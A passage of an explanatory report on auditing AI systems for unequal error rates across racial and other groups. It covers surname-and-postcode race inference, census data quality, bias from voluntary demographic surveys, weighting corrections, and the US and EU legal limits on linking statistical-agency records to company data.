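A chatbot may know only a user's first name. Tables of first names by race exist, but they do not come from the census. When LinkedIn added first names to BISG, the estimates did not improve meaningfully. Using first names and surnames without postcodes gave slightly better results overall but worse results for smaller groups.

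An evaluator can infer much less from a first name alone. Suppose 20% of group B and 5% of group A have first names from a certain set. A user with such a name has about a 14% chance of belonging to group B, compared with 4% for users in general. If the chatbot fails 8% of group B and 5% of group A regardless of name, an evaluator who weights users by their probability of belonging to each group would measure a gap of 0.05 points instead of the actual 3. More varied names would help somewhat, but many users also give a nickname or a false name.

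First names are more useful for testing whether a chatbot reacts to the names themselves. An evaluator can send it identical questions under different names and compare the replies, without data on any real user. But this test would miss a chatbot that misunderstands a group's dialect, because the wording would never vary.

### How much errors in the census matter

BISG's accuracy depends on the census tables it uses, but the noise that the Census Bureau added in 2020 seems to have done little harm. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021), discussed earlier, BISG predicted North Carolina voters' self-reported race about as accurately with a trial version of the noise as with swapping.

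In the earlier example of census adjustment, a block with 20 members of a group appeared on average to have 17.3. This lowers the odds that a resident belongs to the group by about 13%, so a probability of 60% falls to 56%. The error is larger in blocks with only one or two members, but an evaluator can avoid much of it by using bigger areas. McCartan and colleagues found that using 2010 census figures for blocks, rather than for larger tracts, identified the most likely group slightly more often but gave worse probabilities overall. They attribute this to census errors, which matter more in small areas.

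Other errors may matter more than the noise. *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2022) reports the Bureau's estimate that the 2020 census missed 3.3% of Black residents and 5% of Hispanic residents. The neighbourhood part of the formula would not change if the census missed the same share everywhere, but the share probably varied from place to place. The tables also become less accurate every year as people move.

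Many evaluators take their neighbourhood figures from the American Community Survey, which is more recent than the census but reaches only a sample of households. If a neighbourhood had 40 members of a group and a survey reached one resident in ten, it would include about four of them on average, but could by chance include one or eight. Ordinary formulas for confidence intervals ignore this uncertainty. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) offers a way to include it in the final interval.

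### The proposal to stop asking about race

A larger threat to BISG came in September 2026, when the Census Bureau proposed a rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), that would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census form. The Bureau argues that the census should be "colorblind" and that questions about race should not distort a count meant for dividing seats in Congress among the states. A separate part of the rule would exclude noncitizens without green cards from that count.

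The public had until 2 November to comment. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reports nearly 150,000 comments, most of them opposed, while 45 House Republicans wrote in support. In mid-November the Bureau was still reviewing the comments and had not announced a final rule. It must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions by 1 April 2028, according to the campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026). According to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), lawsuits are likely, Congress has the final say over the census, and a new president could reverse the plan in 2029.

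The federal government would still have data on race under the proposal. Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the Bureau could still ask about race in the American Community Survey and take information from government records. The Bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts from those records, or whether the records would replace people's own answers. Civil rights advocates object that using records would let the government decide what race people are.

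The survey could supply neighbourhood figures for BISG, but those for small groups would be more uncertain. The survey would also become less accurate indirectly, because the Bureau adjusts its results to population estimates that build on the census. The June 2026 order against noise may further reduce the detail available for small places.

Surnames are a harder problem, because a reliable table of surnames by race requires knowing the surname and race of a very large number of people. Voter files are a limited substitute, since most states do not ask voters their race. A newer method, *ℓBISG* (2026), replaces the surname table with lists of names associated with each group. In Florida and North Carolina it performed as well as standard BISG. If it works as well elsewhere, evaluators might not need new surname tables, but they would still need to know the racial makeup of each neighbourhood.

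Evaluators could also keep using the old tables, as LinkedIn did with those from 2010. But the way people describe themselves can change quickly. Between 2010 and 2020, the share of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 2.9% to 10.2%, and the Bureau attributes much of the increase to changes in how it asked the question and processed the answers. A table from 2020 may describe the population of 2035 poorly.

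### Whether inferring race is an intrusion

BISG infers race without asking people, so they have no chance to refuse. A woman who left the race question blank on every form would still be assigned probabilities based on how people who share her surname and people in her neighbourhood had answered. Those probabilities could lead an evaluator to treat her as a member of a group she doesn't identify with.

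Kenny and colleagues regard accurate inference as a privacy risk in itself. They argue that the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy largely to protect people's answers about race, yet anyone with a voter list and the published tables can still predict many of those answers correctly. They accept that this does not violate differential privacy. Several specialists in differential privacy objected to their interpretation of the finding. An observer could draw the same conclusion about a person whose own answer was missing from the census, just as a medical study can show that a smoker is at risk whether or not that smoker took part.

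That is a good defence of the Census Bureau but not of an operator that applies the tables to its own users. The operator creates new information about each person, which someone could misuse even if it is only a guess. Assigning people to their most likely group is the most intrusive method, because it produces a list of names with a race beside each.

Weighting allows a less intrusive approach. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how Meta's advertising system collects the surnames and postcodes of people who have seen an advertisement. When a batch is large enough, the system sends it to a separate tool, which estimates the racial make-up of the whole batch and adds noise. The system then clears the batch, so it does not need to keep a racial estimate for any individual. LinkedIn's design deletes individual estimates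 after each test.

These precautions greatly reduce the risk of a leak, but they don't mean that people have consented. LinkedIn partly addresses this by letting members opt out, although that protects only those who know about the measurement. If many members of one group opt out, perhaps because they have the most reason to fear being classified, the measurement will become less reliable for that group.

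## When people choose whether to supply their group label

A member who opts out of LinkedIn's proxy measurement leaves a small gap in a very large dataset. But when an evaluator asks people to state their group, most may not reply, and those who do may have had better or worse results from the AI system than those who don't. Neither secure computation nor differential privacy can correct for the missing people, because secure computation only adds up the labels it receives, and privacy noise makes the total less precise without changing its average.

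### How the decision to answer distorts an error rate

In the running example, the system makes errors on 32 of group B's 400 members, or 8%. Suppose the operator asks every user to state their group. People the system failed may be more willing to answer because they want someone to notice the problem, or less willing because they no longer trust the operator. The table shows the average result for group B.

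| Share answering, among those the system failed | Share answering, among the rest | Answers from those it failed | Answers from the rest | Measured error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | 15% | 4.8 | 55.2 | 8.0% |
| 30% | 15% | 9.6 | 55.2 | 14.8% |
| 15% | 30% | 4.8 | 110.4 | 4.2% |

If people the system failed are k times as likely to answer as others, the odds of an error among those who answer are k times the true odds. Group B's true odds are 32 to 368, or 0.087. If k is 2, the odds among those who answer are 0.174, which is an error rate of 14.8%.

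A larger survey makes the mistake harder to spot. With about 65 answers, as in the second row, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 23% and still includes the true rate. If group B had 40,000 members, about 6,500 would answer, and the interval would run from 13.9% to 15.7%.

The effect on the gap depends on whether errors change the chance of answering in group A as they do in group B. If errors double the chance in both groups, the measured error rates are 14.8% for group B and 9.5% for group A, and the 3-point gap looks like 5.3 points. If errors halve the chance in group B but don't change it in group A, the measured rates are 4.2% for group B and 5% for group A, and the system appears to serve group B slightly better.

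A group's reluctance to supply labels doesn't by itself distort its measured error rate. Suppose 5% of group B and 20% of group A supplied their labels, and errors played no part in anyone's decision. The measured rates would still average 8% and 5%, but the evaluator would have labels for only 20 members of group B, far too few for a useful estimate.

The timing of the question therefore matters. In their paper on the InfoJobs protocol, He and colleagues favour asking applicants after the hiring decision, so that nobody needs to fear their answer will count against them. But rejected applicants then know the outcome when they decide whether to answer, and the paper leaves open how this affects their willingness. Apple's IDs in Wallet has a related problem. According to Partnership on AI, it requests demographic data at the end of set-up, so anyone who gives up earlier because an identity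 check keeps failing would never see the request.

An operator could ask for the group label when people open an account, before the system has made any decision about them. The system's errors then could not influence their decision to answer. The people who answer might still differ from the rest. For example, people who are uncomfortable with technology might both skip the question and take worse photographs.

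### How many people answer

The US census avoids much of this problem because the law requires people to answer and census workers visit households that don't reply. It still misses some people, and those who reply may not answer fully. Partnership on AI cites research in which asking about citizenship led people to skip more of the form and made them less likely to report Hispanic household members.

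Operators can only ask people for their group label, and few people seem to give it. LinkedIn's 6% is not quite a response rate, since some members may never have noticed its survey on race. Meta does not appear to have published a rate for Instagram. In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), an interview study of people who work on algorithmic fairness, one participant described response rates to optional demographic surveys in American finance as incredibly low.

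*The State of Diversity and Inclusion in Apache* (2023) reports that 624 of roughly 7,500 contributors to Apache's open-source projects, or 8.3%, answered a diversity survey in 2020. In 2022 the response rate was 5.8%. These rates are for software contributors rather than a company's customers.

If 6% of people supplied their group label, the evaluator in the running example would have labels for 24 members of group B, and the system would have failed about two of them.

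Reminders might help, but they conflict with some privacy protections. For example, a census office would send reminders only to people who didn't answer, but the dummy values in the InfoJobs protocol prevent the platform from doing this.

### What weighting can repair

Survey researchers usually correct for missing answers by weighting, or counting some respondents more than once to stand in for similar people who did not reply. Suppose half of group B is under 40 and has an error rate of 12%, while the other half is older and has a rate of 4%. If 10% of the younger members and 20% of the older ones answer, the measured rate is 6.7%. Counting each younger respondent ten times and each older one five times gives the true rate of 8%.

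Weighting by age works here because, within each age band, the people who answered had the same error rate as those who didn't. If people the system failed were twice as likely to answer as everyone else in their age band, the measured error rate would be too high in both bands, and weighting by age could not correct it.

Unlike an ordinary pollster, the operator knows the outcome for every user and lacks only the labels, so it can weight answers by outcome. If 30% of all the people the system failed supply their label, and 15% of everyone else do, the evaluator can count each answer from the first set 3.3 times and each from the second 6.7 times. This brings group B back to 32 errors among 400 people. He et al. note that two parties can compute such weighted sums under encryption.

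Weighting by outcome assumes that errors affect people's willingness to answer equally in every group. Suppose instead that only 15% of the group B members whom the system failed answer, while 30% of all other users do. Those members are such a small part of the total that the overall response rate is still 29% for people the system failed, compared with 30% for the rest. After weighting, the evaluator would measure an error rate of 4.3% for group B and 5.1% for group A, and would have no sign that these rates were wrong.

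He and colleagues consider it quite likely that people's willingness to supply their group label depends on the label itself. If it does, the evaluator cannot recover the true rate from the collected data without further assumptions. The evaluator can report a range instead, but it may be too wide to act on. In the second row of the table, about 10 of group B's 65 respondents experienced an error. If the evaluator knows only that the group has 400 members, any number of the other 335 could also have experienced one, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 86%.

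LinkedIn considered correcting its survey statistically before it turned to BISG. Badrinarayanan and colleagues write that the company did not believe the corrected estimates could be reliable enough to guide decisions. That seems reasonable, because the survey's respondents were much more senior than other members.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested how often hiding some labels changed which bias-reduction method an audit recommended. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 54%. Tomar hid the labels only from the bias-reduction software and measured every result with the full set. An operator that relies on volunteers doesn't have the full set, so these results don't show that missing labels matter little in its audits.

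### A survey of European job seekers

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He et al.) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about how they would want an encrypted audit of hiring software to work, and analysed 795 of the responses. Participants ranked seven features of such an audit by importance. They also chose between pairs of imaginary audits five times, with the option of rejecting both. The study used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. The table shows the estimates for four of the features, as percentages that add up to 100% across all seven.

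| Feature | Importance when ranked directly | Importance in simulated choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| How the audit protects privacy | 19.1% | 15.1% |
| What information it collects | 17.6% | 10.8% |
| What kind of fairness it aims for | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Payment | 7.8% | 23.6% |

Payment mattered least when people ranked the features and most when they chose between complete designs. Part of this difference may come from the method. The importance of a feature in the simulated choices depends on the options offered, and payment ranged from nothing to a $5 gift card. If the maximum had been $1, payment would probably have mattered less. Also, the participants came from Prolific, where people take surveys for money, so they may care more about payment than most job seekers do.

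Participants then rated individual options on a scale that the researchers converted to 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. Anonymising and encrypting the data scored 76. Doing both and also splitting the data so that no single organisation could read them scored 86. The higher score is encouraging for secret sharing, especially since participants saw it explained with pictures instead of mathematics. Participants preferred research centres (77) and non-profits (73) to specialised companies (57) for storing the data. They also preferred auditors and regulators (74) to the software's developers (64) as the body in charge. An audit without payment scored 40, and one that paid $5 scored 80.

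More surprisingly, requests for more data or broader use of it scored higher. Requests for demographic data alone scored 67, compared with 75 for requests that also covered hiring decisions and qualifications. Using the data to both develop and evaluate hiring software scored 79, compared with 72 for evaluation alone. He and colleagues suggest that people felt their data would contribute more to fairness. Another possible reason is that job seekers want an audit to consider their qualifications. Choosing the most qualified candidates was also the most popular aim, ahead of treating demographic groups similarly.

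Groups differed in ways that could affect who takes part. Encryption without splitting scored 80 among non-white participants and 74 among white participants. Participants under 45 responded more strongly to payment than older ones, so an audit that pays people may attract a younger sample.

These scores are average ratings, so a score of 76 does not mean that 76% of people would take part. Nobody in the survey had to decide whether to give their ethnicity to a hiring platform's auditor after a rejection. Participants also had to answer three questions correctly to show they understood the background, whereas a real applicant may look at a consent page for only a few seconds. The results are useful for choosing between designs, such as whether the third party should be a university or a company, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many people will answer or whether those people will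 be typical.

One experiment suggests that surveys can greatly underestimate how much payment affects people's decisions to share data. In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users*, Berke, Mahari and colleagues (2024) had 6,325 people download their Amazon purchase histories and then asked them to share the files. Some were offered 5, 20 or 50 cents. The researchers asked those who refused whether they would hypothetically accept a larger amount. An increase in payment had six times as much effect on the real decisions as on the hypothetical ones. The comparison is imperfect because only people who had already refused answered the hypothetical question, and people may treat their purchase history differently from their ethnicity.

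Like payment, showing people the exact data they were about to share also raised the odds that they would share it, by a factor of nearly 1.5. People who were offered 20 cents and shown their data shared it more often than people who were offered 50 cents and not shown it.

### Why people may refuse

Partnership on AI based its account of the risks on 38 experts and earlier research, not on a poll of the communities concerned. One risk it describes is misuse, as with a tool that the US government developed to guide programmes for reducing reoffending and later used in decisions about transferring prisoners, with racially unequal results. Encryption and noise can make such misuse harder, but they do not determine which questions an organisation uses the data to answer.

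A form's categories may also not fit everyone. If it offers only "man" and "woman", a non-binary person must give a wrong answer or skip the question. Partnership on AI warns that people may be less likely to answer if forms often misrepresent their identities or if they face violence because of those identities. Letting people describe themselves in their own words would help, but someone must then sort the answers into groups, and many of those groups will be very small.

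People may also doubt that anything will change. Partnership on AI considers collecting demographic data unjustifiable without a clear purpose and a plan for using the data responsibly. It also observes that companies may avoid looking for bias because they could face legal consequences if they find discrimination and have no plan to address it. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, question whether better methods and more data can overcome discrimination at all.

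Other advocates want the data. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2022), in *Meta’s Racial Identification Data Survey Holds Promise*, welcomed the Instagram survey and called good data essential to identifying and eliminating bias. The two positions are compatible, since a community may want discrimination measured without trusting the company offering to measure it.

This distrust can bias the results. If the people a system has failed are the least willing to help its operator, the measured error rate will be too low. Partnership on AI recommends specific outreach to communities at risk of underrepresentation. Outreach would produce more answers, but it would reduce the bias only if it also persuaded the people with the worst experiences to answer.

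### Recruiting people to test the system

Instead of asking the operator's users for their group, an evaluator can pay a panel of volunteers to state theirs and try the system. The National Physical Laboratory tested police face search in much this way, with 401 volunteers. A panel needs no user records, and its members agree to take part before they know whether the system will fail for them. The evaluator should pay them whether or not they succeed, because people who run into errors may otherwise drop out.

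Paid participants seem willing to give their labels. He and colleagues report an ethnic group for all but one of the 795 people in their analysis, each of whom received €2 for about ten minutes. Because their first participants were mostly white, they recruited another 300 non-white people. An evaluator could also recruit equal numbers from groups A and B. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point gap, the panel would need about 1,060 people from each group. If each person tested the system once for €2, payments would total about €4,200.

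Panels also have selection problems. In Berke and colleagues' sample, 10% of participants were 55 or older, compared with 38% of American adults. Suppose the system fails 13% of group B's older members and 5% of its younger members. The true rate would be about 8%, but the rate measured on a panel with this age profile would be 5.8%. Weighting by age would correct this if the older people on the panel resembled other older people. But those on the panel may well be more comfortable with technology than others their age, and then the corrected rate would still be too low.

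A more serious limitation is that test conditions may differ from real use. Volunteers who photograph their faces for an identity check may have newer phones and better lighting than the people who depend on the service. A volunteer asking a chatbot about an imaginary eviction may write more calmly and formally than someone about to lose their home. Partnership on AI's experts stressed assessment after release because tests beforehand cannot reveal every problem. A panel also cannot easily test a tax audit or a mortgage refusal, which depend on a person's real history.

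Panel members could instead share records of their real use, as Berke and colleagues' participants did. Of those who completed the study, 79% agreed to share, and they had also stated their race, age and gender. An evaluator could collect job applications or chatbot conversations this way without the operator's agreement, but the operator can still make this difficult. Berke and colleagues had to stop collecting data on 20 March 2023, when Amazon took down the page where people downloaded their histories.

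## What the law lets agencies, operators and evaluators do

A statistical agency could avoid many of these problems because it has already collected people's details, often with the legal power to require an answer. An operator could send the agency a list of users and mark those for whom the system made an error. The agency would add group labels from its own records, so nobody would have to ask the users anything. It would then return a table showing 32 errors among the 400 members of group B and 500 among the 10,000 members of group A.

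This works only if the agency has good labels, can match them to the operator's users, and can answer with totals that expose no one. It must also be legal, which is probably the hardest condition to meet in the United States.

### What the Dutch audit needed

The audit of DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, met all of these conditions. According to *DUO CUB*, the audit's code repository, because of European data protection law DUO did not collect students' origins. But it had their citizen service numbers, which it sent to Statistics Netherlands. Algorithm Audit reports that DUO requested figures on the origins of 1,401 groups of students, such as those with a particular combination of age, type of education and distance from their parents. The figures arrived on 6 May 2024, about two months after the government announced the study.

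The accountancy firm PwC had used migration statistics for postcodes as a proxy, and could not establish with certainty whether DUO had treated like cases alike. The agency's figures answered that question. They also showed that the disparity grew when staff selected students for checks, which an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed. Among students the algorithm had rated as high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those of non-European background as those of Dutch origin. Among students rated as low risk, they were 1.8 times as likely. Holstege and colleagues report that the government apologised in 2024 and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

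The labels were good but not ideal, because Statistics Netherlands records where people and their parents were born, not the ethnicity they would state themselves. It counts the grandchildren of immigrants as Dutch, so the audit could not show whether DUO treated them worse. The US census asks people their race, but one person often answers for a whole household, and the 2030 form may omit the question.

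Matching would also be harder for many AI systems. A bank knows its customers' legal names and dates of birth, while a chatbot operator may have only an email address and a nickname. DUO was a public body that wanted the figures, but if an operator refuses to send its records, an agency can't match them.

### A credit score tested against census records

The closest American precedent is a study of credit scores. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit bureau records to census answers, surveys and tax returns for more than 25 million people. Two of the researchers work at the Census Bureau, which reviewed the results for confidentiality before publication.

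VantageScore 4.0 is a commercial score that lenders use to predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt. In one test, among people aged 35 to 42 with the same score of 650, 61% of Black people fell behind in the next four years, compared with 47% of white people. The score therefore underestimated the difference in risk between the two groups.

VantageScore's own study, which used ZIP codes as a proxy for race, had found no such bias. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and concluded that the proxy was the main reason for the disagreement. Suppose, for example, that half of the people with a score of 650 live in ZIP codes where 60% of them are Black, and the other half in ZIP codes where 20% are. Everyone else is white, and each group's rate is the same in every ZIP code. Weighting people by these shares would shrink the 14-point gap to 2.3 points.

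Accurate labels were not enough to determine whether the score is fair. Among people with the same later repayment record, Black people still had lower scores. A lender might conclude that the score is too generous to Black borrowers, while a Black borrower who always pays on time could reasonably conclude the opposite.

The study shows that the Bureau can link a company's records to census answers and allow researchers to publish findings about a named product. But the study was research on access to credit nationwide. A regulator seeking evidence against one lender would face different legal questions.

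### Title 13 and the ban on harmful use

US law allows part of the proposal. Section 8 of the U.S. Code's *Title 13—Census* lets the Census Bureau make "special statistical compilations" for government agencies and private customers, who pay the cost. The tables must not disclose what any particular respondent reported. An operator could therefore ask to buy the table in the running example.

Under Section 9, only sworn Census Bureau staff may examine individual census records, and they may use the information only for "the statistical purposes for which it is supplied". Calculating an error rate is a statistical task, but checking a company's software may not be one of the purposes for which people supplied their race.

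Section 8 also bars anyone from using the information it covers to harm a respondent or any "other person to whom such information relates". The only exception is for prosecuting violations of Title 13. Suppose a regulator obtains an operator's records, pays the Bureau to add up errors by race, and sues the operator over the 3-point gap. The operator could argue that a table of its own errors relates to it, since "person" in US statutes normally includes companies. The regulator could reply that the Bureau supplied only information about the users' race, and that the ban exists to protect people who answer the census. The wording allows both arguments, so a cautious agency would probably refuse.

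A second law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), applies to federal statistical agencies generally. If an agency has promised to use data only for statistics, the U.S. Code forbids it to disclose them in identifiable form for any other use without the respondent's informed consent. The U.S. Code (2018) defines other uses to include regulation and law enforcement that affect "a particular identifiable respondent".

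A table about 400 people would not normally identify any of them, so CIPSEA might not prevent a regulator from using it. But if the operator gave its own records to the agency under a promise of confidentiality, the operator would be a respondent too, and a table about that one company would identify it. The regulator would then need the operator's consent, and Title 13 could still prevent the use.

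Encryption would not remove these obstacles, because it does not change the purpose for which someone wants the answer. It does protect each side's records from the other. In the matching system that the Bureau's xD team demonstrated, the Bureau never sees the operator's individual outcomes.

The law is therefore more permissive of general statistics than of evidence against one company. Regulators have long used published census tables in enforcement, as they did when they relied on BISG in the case against the car lender. The difficulty arises when a regulator asks the Bureau to combine confidential census answers with one company's records to penalise that company.

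### Secure research data centres

Outside researchers can apply to work with confidential records in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure facility run by the Census Bureau and its partners. These researchers take the same oath of confidentiality as the Bureau's staff. A project that uses census records must benefit the Bureau's statistical programmes, and staff check the results before researchers can take them away.

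This could suit a university team studying how hiring software affects different groups across an industry. It would be a poor fit for an operator that releases a new model every month or a regulator preparing a case, because neither is mainly trying to improve official statistics.

The choice of route also affects how the results must protect individuals. The Department of Commerce's order against adding noise covers a commissioned table that uses protected census data, so the Census Bureau would have to protect group B's error count another way, such as by rounding it to 30 or withholding it. The Bureau exempts outside researchers' own reports from the order, so the researchers could publish the count with noise at an epsilon of 1 if the Bureau's reviewers agreed.

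### Why consent to an employer is doubtful

Article 9 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other subjects unless an exception applies. It does not cover age or gender, although European law also prohibits discrimination on those grounds. An operator can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules. This is partly why InfoJobs used age and gender in its trial.

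He and his colleagues conclude that a company monitoring a system after release can realistically use only one of the GDPR's exceptions, explicit consent. People must give that consent freely, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers this unlikely when one side has much more power than the other. For example, a job applicant may worry that she won't get the job if she refuses to tell the employer her ethnicity.

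That is why the InfoJobs protocol has an independent third party ask the question only after the hiring decision and use the answers only to monitor fairness. This makes consent more credible but doesn't guarantee that it is valid, because applicants still arrive from the hiring platform's website and may not believe that the two organisations are separate. He and colleagues leave open who could qualify as the third party and how it should be governed.

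The GDPR lets national law authorise the use of sensitive data for statistics. If such a law covers a national statistical office's work and protects the people in the data, the office does not need a student's consent each time it produces a table.

### What the AI Act permits after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, created a separate exception in Article 10(5) that allowed providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception covered only high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring software. According to He and colleagues, it was also limited to the data used to train, validate and test a system, so a provider could not use it to check how the finished product treated real applicants.

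The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The first paragraph of Article 4a keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and still ties it to the rules on examining datasets. The second extends permission to the organisations that use such systems (deployers) and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

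He and colleagues wrote before the final text appeared and expected the wider exception to exclude monitoring after release. The adopted wording makes this less clear, because the second paragraph covers possible biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and does not mention training or testing data. The preamble adds that deployers' actions can cause bias, and gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits.

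On a natural reading, an employer could therefore use ethnicity data to check the decisions of its hiring software, while the developer of the same software would have only the narrower permission. This would be odd, since the developer is usually better placed to fix any problem the check finds. Courts or regulators may interpret the two paragraphs more consistently.

Anyone using Article 4a must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The simulations by Zaccour and colleagues would support that claim, since synthetic records made very unequal systems look fair. The operator must also replace names with codes or use similar protections, control who has access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

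Under Article 4a, no other party may receive or access the sensitive data, and this is the condition that matters most for outside auditing. An operator can give an auditor the finished table but not the labels behind it, so the auditor has to trust the operator's records. The article also gives permission only to providers and deployers, so independent evaluators need another legal basis.

| Who wants to use ethnicity data | Most likely legal basis | Main limit |
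|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Article 4a, first paragraph | Tied to checks on datasets, and no access for outsiders |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, or provider or deployer of any other system | Article 4a, second paragraph | No access for outsiders |
| Independent third party | Explicit consent | People may refuse |
| National statistical office | National law on statistics | The office may lack suitable labels |

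The new permission creates no general duty to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the obligations for hiring software and similar high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities listed the wider use of sensitive data among their main concerns about the proposal, according to Mondaq. The final conditions partly address that concern, but they also make it harder for anyone outside the company to check its work.

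### Whether secret shares and randomised labels are personal data

An operator might try to satisfy the ban on outside access by splitting each label into secret shares and giving an auditor one of them. This works only if a share is not personal data.

An ethnicity label split into two shares may still count as personal data, because the two holders could restore it by combining their shares. The argument against this is that each share on its own is a random number. If the holders are independent of each other and contracts prevent them from pooling their shares, neither has a realistic way to learn anyone's ethnicity.

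In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people. An EU banking authority had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The comments remained personal data for the authority because it could link the codes to names, and it had to judge its duty to inform people from its own position, not Deloitte's.

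This supports the idea that the same data can have a different legal status in different hands, but it doesn't settle the status of secret shares. Deloitte could read the comments but did not know who had written them, whereas the hiring platform in the InfoJobs protocol knows who each applicant is but cannot read her label. The third party has a stronger argument that it does not hold personal data once it has deleted the original answers, since it then has only random numbers and identifiers that it cannot connect to names. Before that, it holds readable ethnicity data and clearly needs a legal basis. He and colleagues ask for consent at the start, which is sensible whether or not the shares count as personal data.

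Randomised labels are much harder to defend as anonymous, and therefore outside data protection law, than noisy totals for large groups, because each label is attached to a person. With two groups and an epsilon of 4.5, the label is correct about 99% of the time. Even a wrong label can be personal data, because the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate information about them corrected. At an epsilon of 0.1, the label is correct only 52.5% of the time, and an operator could plausibly claim that it reveals almost nothing, but labels that noisy would be useless for an audit of ordinary size.

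Legislation may eventually clarify this. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a test similar to the court's to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The proposal is part of a separate Digital Omnibus, which as of July 2026 still had to go through the legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

### Public trust in the agencies

Where the law allows an agency to help, there are good reasons to prefer it to a company or a new third party. It already has the labels, so an audit does not require another database of people's ethnicity. An operator that asks millions of users for their race creates a new risk for all of them, including those its system treats well. The agency's staff also know how to publish tables safely and have no commercial interest in the result.

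The main objection is that people and businesses answer official surveys partly because they believe nobody will use their answers against them. Anderson and Seltzer (2005) trace this reasoning in American business statistics back more than a century. President Taft's proclamation for the 1910 census extended it to individuals. Regulators, courts and members of Congress have repeatedly challenged it since.

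Anderson and Seltzer also discuss a dispute that began when the Federal Trade Commission demanded copies of census forms that the St. Regis Paper Company had kept. The Supreme Court sided with the Commission in 1961. Congress then changed Title 13, which now makes such copies immune from legal process. Congress evidently thought that businesses' willingness to answer the census mattered more than the evidence regulators could have obtained.

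Group totals can also damage trust. During the Second World War, the Census Bureau gave the US military counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which helped the military remove them from their homes. An AI audit has a very different purpose, but people who remember that history may reasonably object to any new use of census answers that they did not agree to.

How strongly people would react is hard to predict. Research on the citizenship question suggests they respond to what they think the government might do with their answers. An audit meant to protect minorities might reassure some of them, but many would probably hear only that the Bureau had matched their answers to a company's files. Businesses have a more direct reason to worry, because the Bureau's work could help regulators penalise them. If it did, some might answer its surveys less fully, which would also damage statistics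 unrelated to AI.

A voluntary service would carry less risk. An operator that commissions a table about itself, as DUO did, knows what it is agreeing to, and other companies have little reason to feel threatened. But the operators that most need an audit may be especially reluctant to request one.
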